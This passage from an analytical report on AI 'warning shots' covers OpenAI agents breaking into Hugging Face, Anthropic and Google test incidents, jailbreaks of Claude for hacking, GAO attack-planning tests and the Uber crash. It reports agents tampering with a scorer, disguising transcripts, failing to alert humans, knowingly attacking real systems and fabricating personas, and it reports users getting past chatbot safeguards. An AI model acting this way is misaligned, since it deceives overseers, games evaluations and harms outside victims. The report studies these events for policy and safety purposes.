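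The researchers also corrected the account of the motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. They had no need to steal answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had found a way to work out the flag for any exercise. But they had read the academic paper on ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail anyone who had not used the intended weakness. Many had exercises that OpenAI's models had never solved, and some of these were impossible. Hundreds of agents therefore worked together on ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run that check on transcripts, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

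Many agents noticed that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the board, and took that as permission. Some refused to take part. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the researchers found between three and six agents that briefly considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, and none that did. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agents had disguised some of their steps. The disguises were small and were aimed at the scoring program, but human investigators would read the same transcripts.

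OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists three. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, another team found related activity, and on 5 July the crash led to a formal security investigation. The leaders who handled the crash did not know what the first team had seen. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded more quickly to some of the early signs.

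The investigation had serious limits. The researchers spent six days on the premises and looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine how agents took over part of OpenAI's own network. They relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They saw no sign that it had misled them but could not rule it out. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Jackson and Ford objected that OpenAI had chosen both the investigators and what they could see. The researchers' account of that week is detailed, and it embarrassed OpenAI enough that a whitewash seems unlikely. Much less is public about what the agents did the following week.

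### From unknown hacker to "rogue AI"

For five days in July, people knew about the break-in but not who was behind it. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, recalls that many experts assumed a foreign government was probing Hugging Face's defences. On 20 July, Axios still described the event as a new type of cyberattack, in which AI ran the whole operation instead of helping a human with parts of it (*Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). If nothing more had emerged, people would have classified the incident as misuse.

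OpenAI's announcement reported no new damage, but it changed what people thought had caused the harm, and the tone of the coverage changed too. Newport's *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?* collects some of the reactions. The Wall Street Journal wrote of "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares", and the Associated Press joked that "to be fair, James Cameron did warn us". This is about as close as real events come to an experiment on attribution, and the result fits the theory that misalignment alarms people more than the same damage done by a criminal. However, the announcement also brought in one of the most famous companies in the world, which may explain some of the change in tone.

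The news spread well beyond the technology press. Austria's public broadcaster, ORF, and Deutsche Welle both ran stories of an AI escaping or going rogue, which ndurner criticised in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*. The sport and pop-culture site The Ringer published an explainer, *Hugging Who?* (2026). Furze's *Rogue AI* reports that one podcaster's essay about the agents drew most of a million views in a weekend. Headlines and page views show only that people came across the story, so polls taken afterwards are a better guide to what they thought of it.

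The incident drew attention when it was first reported and again after the August findings. Early reports compared it to a student breaking into the teacher's house to steal the answer key, a comparison that a source gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After the August findings, Cotra updated the comparison for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), saying that the students had stolen the answer key and were now looking for the surveillance footage to swap it out. Platformer's columnist, who had repeated the first version, wrote that the truth was stranger and described the story as roaring back to life.

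Many people called the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI used the phrase on 26 August to mean evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That is close to the sense used here, since the company was warning about larger future losses of control. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* called the incident "the clearest warning shot so far". An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that it looked like a big warning shot from outside, but that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while".

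Many of those who used the phrase already worried about AI, so their use of it does not show that anyone changed their mind. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) is better evidence. Nate Soares had once told its writer that he was baffled by how few journalists covered the threat to humanity's survival. The writer did not cover it then because the subject seemed premature at best and scaremongering at worst, but did so after several weeks of incidents and explained why.

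Cotra, by contrast, had long taken the risk seriously. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists what she had got wrong before the investigation, including the number of agents, their motive, and their willingness to hurt their own chances of passing to help the others. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is an impression rather than a measurement, and it rests on a forecast that agents will soon be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company and that such a foothold could grow. Still, Cotra is an expert who became more worried after reading the transcripts, and that is evidence a headline doesn't provide.

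### The reaction in Washington

Politicians moved more slowly than the press. Two members of the House of Representatives cited the incident on 23 July when they introduced a bill that would let the government order AI systems to be shut down, but they had already written the bill. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft was dated 13 July, before anyone outside the companies knew of the break-in.

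The Senate's main response came seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement. On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions. He called the company "reckless" for not doing more once its researchers knew the agents had gone astray (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). The same day, Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

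It is hard to say how much of this was due to the break-in. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic that same week with a public warning about the conduct of AI companies. Hawley's letter cited the break-in alongside warnings from Anthropic researchers, whom it quoted as putting the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. The break-in gave the researchers more to point to, and without their warnings a breach at a company few voters had heard of might have stayed a matter for cybersecurity specialists.

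Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, titled "Rogue AI", on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told the senators, "These are our warning shots. Next time, we may not be so lucky." The senators disagreed about what to do. Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their systems cause. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst, from opposite parties, worried about falling behind China if American companies slowed down. Ruben Gallego doubted that the Chinese government would let AI agents operate unchecked when it restricts its own internet so severely.

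A day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked the court to order the company to keep its agents out of other people's systems, and did not ask for money. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

### Misaligned models or a badly secured test?

Several security experts thought "rogue" was the wrong word. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, compared the models to a dog that is asked to fetch a ball and, because the garden gate is open, fetches one from the park down the road. Its owner wouldn't call the dog rogue, but would admit to having underestimated how literally it would take the task. On this view, the break-in happened because OpenAI set the models a hacking test and relaxed the controls.

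Others criticized OpenAI's precautions. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes, as such isolated environments are usually called, are "notoriously insecure", and that this one was never truly sealed because the agents could reach the software service. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect sensitive systems from the internet. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, called OpenAI's precautions "amateur hour" in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*. The security company Bitdefender quoted the researcher Eryk Salvaggio, who objected that talk of rogue models leaves out the fact that OpenAI removed its own safeguards.

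The best evidence for this reading comes from OpenAI. When it reran the test with the instructions and software it uses with its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had programs that monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents for signs of trouble, but it did not use them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

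The case for misalignment begins with the task itself. OpenAI told the models to solve exercises, and hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do that, as Hobbhahn put it in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Haggstrom adds that it is no comfort if the models never invented a goal of their own. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips destroys everything else to make more of them. That system too is only doing what somebody asked, so a model can be dangerous even if it has not "gone rogue" by this definition.

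The August findings strengthened this side. When Buckley gave his interview in July, everyone thought the agents were after the answers. The findings showed that the agents already had the flags and attacked a company to deceive whoever, or whatever, was marking the test. Some of them recognised that this was wrong and refused, which suggests that the set-up permitted the attack but did not force it. OpenAI also traced part of the behaviour to training, which better security on the July test would not have undone. During one run that helped to produce the unreleased model, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and sent one another messages they should not have sent, and at least some of the probing had earned them rewards.

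One version of the milder reading is still partly right. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor interviewed in July for *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), said that the models never left their assigned goal, and that a model only pretending to pursue that goal would be much worse. Most of the agents were still trying to pass ExploitGym, but some stopped working on their own exercises and gathered access and credentials for the group. Ó hÉigeartaigh also said there was no sign of an attempt to mislead anyone, but he could not have known about the disguised transcripts at the time.

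The incident therefore had both causes, like the Uber death in 2018. OpenAI did not want its models to attack another company, whatever goal they were pursuing, and it describes their behaviour as misaligned. Poor security let the attack reach a real company and go on for so long.

People argue about the label because it affects what they think should happen next. If the problem was security, OpenAI can fix it with better isolation and closer monitoring. Cotra calls relying on those alone a "losing battle", because she expects agents with the same motives to be much better at finding holes in six months. She may be right, but this incident doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had left an opening that a nuclear engineer would have closed. A stronger argument against relying on isolation is that it works only for tests. Agents that do useful work for customers generally need the internet, so their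 safety depends heavily on what they are inclined to do with it.

A third group suspected a publicity stunt. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes a critic who thought AI companies benefit from seeming to have built something out of science fiction, and that reporters on deadline tend to repeat press releases. Buckley, more mildly, asked readers to separate the technical evidence from the marketing. Suspicion of OpenAI's adjectives is fair, but the stunt theory does not fit the facts. Hugging Face reported the crime before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI ended up with a lawsuit, a Senate investigation and expensive delays to its research.

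### Anthropic, Meta and Google look through their own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began. A week later, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The models had not escaped from their tests. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online throughout because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

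The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with the same name, recognised it was real and attacked it anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers worldwide use, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into one company's application, realised the target was real and stopped.

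In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It explained that the models had believed they were in a simulation, and arguably had good reason to. Anthropic withdrew that judgement on 9 September, after finding a fourth incident, from January, and studying the first three more closely. It now called the behaviour misaligned, saying that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless about harm.

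An experiment on Mythos 5 did much to change the assessment. Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through the incident and edited what it saw to look more and more like the real internet. The model more readily admitted that it might be doing real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence left no doubt. If the model had been attacking because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behaviour. Anthropic conceded that it should not have used what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic also found that the research model's good behaviour may have been luck, because that model kept attacking in most reruns.

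These incidents help with the dispute over Hugging Face because the models did not have to break out of containment. The containment failure was entirely human, but different models behaved differently when they had the same access. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic also stressed two differences from the Hugging Face case: each of its runs involved a single model working alone on its assigned task, and it found no attempt to hide evidence.

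More reports followed. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that models it had deliberately connected to the internet had targeted real people. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes this as the most worrying case. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing several people to vouch for it, and when somebody noticed, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Also on 4 August, OpenAI disclosed another break-in, which happened during a test run by Irregular. Meta reported an incident that week too. Google confirmed that its model had also entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express put the number of companies at three in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

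### Did repetition make the warning stronger?

At first, the breach probably looked like the fault of one careless company, but that explanation became harder to believe as more companies came forward. UKTN's *Rogue AIs are wreaking havoc, what is going on?*, published after the third did so, argued that one such incident is concerning, while three in quick succession verge on an emergency. A journalist in The Star also gave the series of incidents, rather than any single case, as the reason for finally writing about human extinction. Several companies and a government institute had found the same kind of behaviour, so nobody had to rely on OpenAI's account.

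Haggstrom saw as early as July that people might come to see such incidents as an ordinary hazard of software testing if several happened and nothing terrible followed. He called that "exactly the wrong reaction", since the models had not yet broken into a hospital or a bank but might well do so later. Gwern had made the same point about the near misses that come before industrial accidents.

People inside the companies seem to have already got used to models escaping. In April Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model, told to try to break out of its sandbox, had succeeded and emailed a researcher about it. In May an OpenAI model got around its restrictions to post some results on a public website. The anonymous employee told Booth that models had broken out before, "and we always try to patch them". If staff thought of escapes as bugs to patch, that may partly explain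 why the team that saw the message board in late May did not raise a larger alarm.

New information about the first incident, rather than another incident like it, revived public interest in late August. This supports the argument that an event has to surprise people before they reconsider anything. People were surprised that 700 agents had cooperated to cover up their cheating, but hardly anyone would be surprised if a fifth company admitted to a misconfigured test.

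The companies treated the incidents as serious once they were public. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. It now expects staff to halt an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that his company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. These are real sacrifices, but they are voluntary and the companies can reverse them.

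Cotra fears that the world may not get another warning this clear. The agents in July focused on deceiving a scoring program and made little attempt to hide from people, although they could easily have tried. More capable agents might hide better, and companies might disclose less, since no state law required OpenAI to report the incident. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins until the company told them.

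## The cyber-espionage campaign run with Claude, 2025: deliberate misuse

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations. The attacks came ten months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. An AI system did most of the hacking in both cases, but people chose the targets in the Claude campaign, so the developer was not the only one to blame.

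### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, in mid-September and spent ten days investigating its extent. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only a handful of them and did not name any.

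People picked the targets and built the software that directed Claude. They got past its safety training by pretending that the work was defensive testing for a security firm. From then on, Anthropic estimated, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. In one stage described in Anthropic's full report, Claude worked for two to six hours and its human operator for five to twenty minutes. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries. Anthropic still called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

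### Why security researchers were unimpressed

Many security researchers complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Reports on hacking campaigns normally list indicators of compromise, which are traces that other organisations can look for in their own networks, but Anthropic published none. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing defences could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic also had to correct its announcement a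 day later, which didn't help its credibility. Claude had made thousands of requests at the peak of the attack, often several per second, but the first version had said thousands per second.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He also acknowledged that people had built the software that ran the attacks, which was the hardest part, and had reviewed Claude's results before it moved on to each next step. Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. His account is more modest than the announcement and easier to believe. A figure like 80 to 90 per cent measures Claude's share of the work but gives little indication of how much the remaining 10 to 20 per cent mattered.

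Others doubted the Chinese connection. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a state group that wanted secrecy would have used its own model, and wondered whether these hackers had wanted Washington to notice them. Klein blamed China partly because the campaign overlapped with earlier Chinese operations and its targets would have suited the Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked office hours, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

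How alarming the campaign should be depends on how much Claude contributed, which is disputed. If Claude only did what ordinary tools do, the campaign was another case of Chinese espionage and revealed little about AI. But if Claude let one operator do the work of ten, many groups that could never have hired ten operators can now attempt such a campaign. The announcement alone could not settle the question, but a second case soon gave some support to the more worrying interpretation.

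### One hacker and the Mexican government

In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, reported that an unknown person had used Claude to steal data from Mexican government agencies. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker took 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records (more than Mexico's population), along with voter records, civil registry files and government employees' credentials. Gambit's researchers did not think a foreign government was involved. Gambit published its full report in April. According to VPNCentral's summary, *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, one attacker breached nine organisations from late December to mid-February.

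Claude resisted at first, warning the user about malicious intent and at one point saying that an honest security tester has no need to hide what they have done. The hacker changed approach and got it to comply, though it still refused some requests. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings, banned the accounts and acknowledged that the hacker had got past Claude's safeguards.

The harm is harder to establish. Nobody has shown what the thief did with the data, if anything. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied having had one. Several other agencies did not immediately comment. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had an interest in a dramatic story. Anthropic's response makes it very likely that someone used Claude to attack Mexican agencies, but it does not confirm the size of the theft.

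If Gambit is right, one person caused a much larger known loss than any in the espionage campaign. But the breach was unlikely to cause alarm, because two of the supposed victims said nothing had happened to them. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) records the breach as an incident because data was stolen, though a database entry alarms few people.

### Blaming the attacker and arming the defender

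Deliberate misuse of AI for hacking can make people very worried without making them hostile to AI development. They blame the attackers and conclude that the victims needed more AI, because a model that finds security weaknesses for an attacker can also find them for the system's owner.

Anthropic made this argument in its disclosure. It asked why anyone should continue to develop and release models that criminals can misuse on this scale, and answered that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". Its investigators had used Claude heavily to analyse the attack. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this answer, though it may still be right. The argument is weakest in assuming that defenders will adopt the new tools about as quickly as attackers do. A water utility in Monterrey, one of the victims on Gambit's list, is unlikely to keep pace with a determined hacker, let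 alone an intelligence service.

American politicians' reaction fit the argument almost exactly. Within two weeks the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to ask Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify. The committee called the findings alarming, but described them as a demonstration of what Chinese hackers could do with American AI and credited Anthropic with a central role in detecting and stopping the campaign. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, appeared at the hearing on 17 December.

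Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the hearing, sounded alarmed. "If we don't get this right, we're screwed," he said, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. But he also said that "this is not about slowing innovation", according to the official transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Shri Thanedar, the senior Democrat on one of the two subcommittees, wanted Congress to renew a law that protects companies when they share information about attacks. He objected to one AI policy, President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Another Republican, Josh Brecheen, asked how AI could protect federal networks. Royal Hansen of Google replied that defenders outnumber attackers and need the same kind of automation, according to *Homeland Republicans Examine Ways to Combat Emerging Cyber Threats*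 (2025).

The Senate investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, whereas Anthropic came to the hearing on this campaign as an expert witness. In both cases, an American company's model had hacked other organisations. The source of harm is probably part of the reason for the different treatment. Anthropic had also caught the hackers and reported them, while OpenAI had missed several warnings, and officials in Washington had become more nervous about AI in the ten months between the two cases.

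The press and the experts were more divided. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported as much scepticism as alarm. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, thought Claude's fabrications might explain why the hackers succeeded so rarely, but still saw the report as a good reason for organisations to invest in cybersecurity. This was a common conclusion, and people could reach it whether or not they believed Anthropic.

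There were exceptions. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, cited the campaign as a reason to regulate AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect Anthropic from its competitors. So Anthropic did face some hostility, but LeCun was accusing it of exaggerating the danger.

Fear of misuse has also delayed at least one product. At a House hearing in June 2026, a speaker quoted in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* described a model considered too dangerous for public release. About fifty large companies received it instead, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. AI companies rarely restrict access to their best models, but this restriction did not limit the development of stronger ones.

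Such cases were becoming ordinary. In the same month as the Mexican disclosure, Amazon reported that a small group had used AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries. By September 2026, Anthropic's periodic report on misuse covered more than thirty groups. A similar attack would now have to do much more harm, such as cutting off power or water for days, to surprise anyone. Even then, if a hostile state carried it out during a crisis, people would direct most of their anger at that state.

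All this is about politicians and specialists. Polls are the way to find out whether the wider public is more afraid of people misusing AI than of AI acting on its own.

### If AI helped to cause a pandemic

People who discuss future warning shots often think first of a pandemic that somebody started with the help of AI. It would inspire far more dread than stolen tax records, but it could teach people something about AI only if they knew that AI had been involved. AI's involvement was unusually easy to discover in the hacking cases. Anthropic was watching the accounts the spies used, and Gambit came across the Mexican hacker's conversations with Claude because they were publicly accessible.

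Investigators of a pandemic would first have to show that the outbreak was not natural. Scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19 and do not know where the 1918 influenza began. Even proof that someone made the pathogen deliberately would not show whether AI had helped, because the pathogen could look the same whether its maker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

The proof would probably have to come from chat records, which may not exist. Companies do not keep every conversation indefinitely, and they are most likely to keep those their safety systems flagged. Those systems may well have missed a conversation that helped somebody make a weapon. If the records did survive, the company would have to find them, connect them with an outbreak that might have begun months later, and admit its part in the catastrophe.

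The use of several models makes this worse, as the Mexican case shows on a small scale. Gambit said the hacker turned to ChatGPT for help whenever Claude ran into trouble. OpenAI said its tools had refused. The two accounts conflict even though there was only one attacker and investigators had extensive transcripts. After a pandemic, each company might hold only an innocent-looking fragment of the record, and if someone ran a model on their own computer, no company would have any record of that use.

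Attribution is still possible. Police might arrest the culprit and find the conversations with the AI on a laptop. The public can also become alarmed without proof, because alarm depends on what people believe. Many people, for example, are certain about where Covid-19 came from. But a belief without proof tends to divide people, and the company they blamed would have every reason to contest it.

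Even if everyone accepted that AI had contributed to a pandemic, the response might resemble the response to hacking. Governments would want vaccines, better monitoring and tighter checks on orders of synthetic DNA, and AI can help with all of these. The pandemic could become an argument for building more AI, at a time when overwhelmed governments had little attention to spare for regulating anything else.

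### An official test before a major attack

Attribution is not a problem in a test. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, posed as ordinary users and asked chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all helped. Two produced plans for bombings meant to cause mass casualties and two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than twelve hours. Every chatbot's safeguards activated at some point, resulting in refusals, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around the safeguards with well-known techniques.

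GAO judged the plans feasible after doing research, surveilling the proposed sites and interviewing experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, mentions some flaws, with misplaced roads in one plan and high walls in another that would have blocked the view of the targets. GAO acknowledged that none of the information was new, but saw the danger in speed, because the chatbots assembled in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months.

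That claim is most in need of support, and security researchers also disagreed about it in the Claude case. Comparing the results with those of investigators who had only a search engine would test it. GAO also did not reveal which chatbot had produced which plan. It ran each chatbot only once, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes, so the test can't show how often the chatbots would comply.

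GAO is nonpartisan and sells no AI, unlike the company behind the blackmail tests. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, but did not dispute that a determined tester who lies about the purpose of a request can obtain harmful material. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, but almost any test that takes seven months to reach the public will have this limitation. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said they were still improving their safeguards.

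Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator who requested the study, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027. She promised that one of her first hearings would deal with AI risks and ways to improve safety. "We need to act now," she told reporters. She still warned of a "bad actor" who would use AI. In a separate request to GAO in March, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had similarly described the threat as malicious actors exploiting the technology. But the test involved no real terrorist to blame, and a bombing plan is of little use to defenders, unlike a skill at finding software flaws. That left the chatbots and their safeguards as the obvious things to fix, and Hassan's proposed hearing is closer to AI regulation than anything Ogles asked for. Carey's *GAO* (2026), on the trade site FireRescue1, instead treated the finding as a matter of preparedness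 for emergency crews.

Hassan also said that the threat was "no longer theoretical", and some evidence besides the test supports this. According to ABC News, authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada had already used AI to plan mass shootings. Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. People had started trying to use chatbots for killing well before GAO published its warning, though no attack on the scale it described had happened by then.

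## The Tempe self-driving death and the misidentified Chinese ship: accidents and near misses

The hackers who used Claude meant to do harm, and most people blamed them for it, but nobody intends an accident. In March 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman in Arizona, and within weeks more Americans said they were afraid of such cars. In spring 2026, according to CNN, a chatbot's mistake almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship. That mistake could have killed far more people than the crash did, yet ten days after CNN's story a journalist complained that nobody seemed to care.

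### The crash in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe at around 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018. A Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit her at roughly 39 miles an hour. She is usually described as the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. But the software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and kept changing the label. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never calculated that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

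The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, because false alarms were common and sudden stops are dangerous too. After the pause it was too late to avoid the pedestrian, and in that situation the system was designed only to slow the car gently and sound a warning, which came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash for the National Transportation Safety Board, and its brake prevented 17 of them and cut the speed to below ten miles an hour in the rest.

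Uber relied on the person behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, to catch such errors. The board found that she had spent about a third of the drive looking down, mostly at her phone, and that she looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. It named her inattention as the probable cause. But it directed much of its criticism at Uber, which had cut each car's crew from two people to one a few months earlier, seldom checked recordings of its operators, and had no proper safety plan. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it, and the board faulted Uber for doing too little about this "automation complacency", which researchers had known about for decades. It also criticised Arizona for barely overseeing the tests, and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk and was probably impaired by drugs.

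### Ten points more fear

The crash is unusual among AI incidents because a survey had asked the public about self-driving vehicles shortly before it happened. AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The share who said they would rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death. Among millennials it rose from 49 to 64 per cent.

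The ten-point change is larger than sampling error would explain, and it lasted. AAA found 71 per cent afraid in January 2019, ten months after the crash. This appears to fit the theory that the first death involving a self-driving car reveals something about all self-driving cars.

The polls can't show that Tempe alone caused the rise in fear. Five days after Herzberg died, a Tesla driver using Autopilot was killed in a crash in California that also made national news. Fear had also stood at 78 per cent in early 2017, so the rise in spring 2018 mostly reversed a recent decline.

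The later figures are harder to compare with the earlier ones because AAA reworded its question in 2020 and added an "unsure" option. On the new wording, the share of people who were afraid rose from around 55 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in early 2023. That rise was bigger than the one after Tempe, and no single death accounts for it. A rise in fear that follows an incident may therefore have other causes.

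AAA also asked only about riding in cars, so its figures don't show whether anyone became more worried about other uses of AI, let alone about the larger harms that a warning shot is supposed to warn of.

### Who answered for it, and how Cruise fared

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had welcomed Uber to the state, promoting it as a place with few rules. Eight days after the crash, he suspended the company's tests there. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family that month, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

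The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failures, even when they had little control over it, and so protects the system and its makers. The description only partly fits Vasquez, who could have watched the road. But Uber had given her alone a dull job that people are known to do badly, and only she was prosecuted.

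Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had no such person to blame, because its taxis in San Francisco carried no driver. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits over safety concerns and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise replied that it had played regulators the full video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to do so, but that a poor internet connection had sometimes interrupted the video and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about the accident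 and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis.

Uber escaped prosecution after its car killed someone, but Cruise faced a criminal case after its car injured a woman whom a human driver had already hit, largely because of what Cruise had not disclosed. Kasperson and colleagues had noted in 1988 that signs of a cover-up cause a kind of alarm that physical damage does not. Regulators seem to have reacted this way, since they let Cruise's rival Waymo keep operating in the same city. It is less clear that the public reacted at all. In AAA's survey, fear of self-driving cars stood at 66 per cent in early 2024, slightly lower than the year before.

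### The ship that nobody boarded

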